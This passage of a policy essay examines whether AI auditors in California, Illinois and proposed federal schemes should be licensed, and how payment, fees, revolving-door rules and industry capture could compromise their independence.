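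In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition describes reputation as a powerful incentive for auditors. It compares AI auditors to accounting firms and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after the fraud came to light. The example also shows the limits of licensing, because Andersen was a licensed firm in a mature profession, auditing figures that others could check, and it still failed to protect Enron's investors.

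Some voluntary schemes specify even less. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that the White House accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies signed, calls for independent external audits but is not binding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, but her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms may audit.

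### The case against licensing

A licence is only useful if the people who write its requirements know what a good auditor can do. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A requirement written in 2027 could make auditors learn tests that are no longer informative by 2029, much as Anthropic's take-home test stopped distinguishing engineers. According to *Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies*, technology companies made a related complaint that the bill might require auditors to make subjective judgements without clear federal guidelines.

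California's laws partly allow for this. The agency must regularly revise its criteria for verification organisations, and registered auditors must follow recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist. But this flexibility means a licence may be weak evidence of competence. The agency could get better evidence by having applicants audit a fictional company whose records and models contain planted flaws, and by changing the exercise each year.

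Licensing can also keep newcomers out. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and split a similar cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a new non-profit with five researchers might have to employ one fewer. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost or charging small firms less.

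Existing firms may welcome such barriers. The chief executive of BABL AI, which audits AI systems, testified in favour of the register. He may well have been right that it would increase trust in audits, but established auditors are also best placed to meet its requirements. A September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns about "regulatory moats" and companies capturing the system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). California's working groups create some risk of capture because engineers from AI companies will help define who is qualified to check such companies.

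### Who pays the auditor

A licensed auditor can still depend on its client for income. Illinois and SB 813 let AI companies pay their auditors, but forbid them to make the payment depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company can still hire someone else next year. An audit firm with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves over a critical report. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* compares this arrangement to a drug company that funds its own trial, picks the investigators and decides which results they may publish.

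Auditors may also hope for a job with the company they are checking. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit. AI companies often pay much more than non-profits, so a researcher could have a strong reason to avoid upsetting a potential employer.

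Stricter rules on moving between companies and auditors would make qualified auditors harder to find. AB 1405 already stops auditors from assigning people to check work they had significant responsibility for at the company in the past 12 months. This is sensible, but those people often understand the company's systems best. The field is so small that a long ban could leave too few people to do the audits.

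Lawmakers could instead collect a fee from every large developer and have a public body assign the auditors. Companies would still pay, but an auditor would not lose work by criticising them. But the public body would have to recognise good auditors, which would increase the need for a reliable test of their competence.

Congress, rather than the states, may end up deciding who qualifies as an auditor. As of late November 2026, there was no comprehensive federal AI law, but several proposals involved outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has privately circulated a draft under which evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce. The draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it could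 displace California's criteria before anyone knows whether those criteria identify competent auditors.
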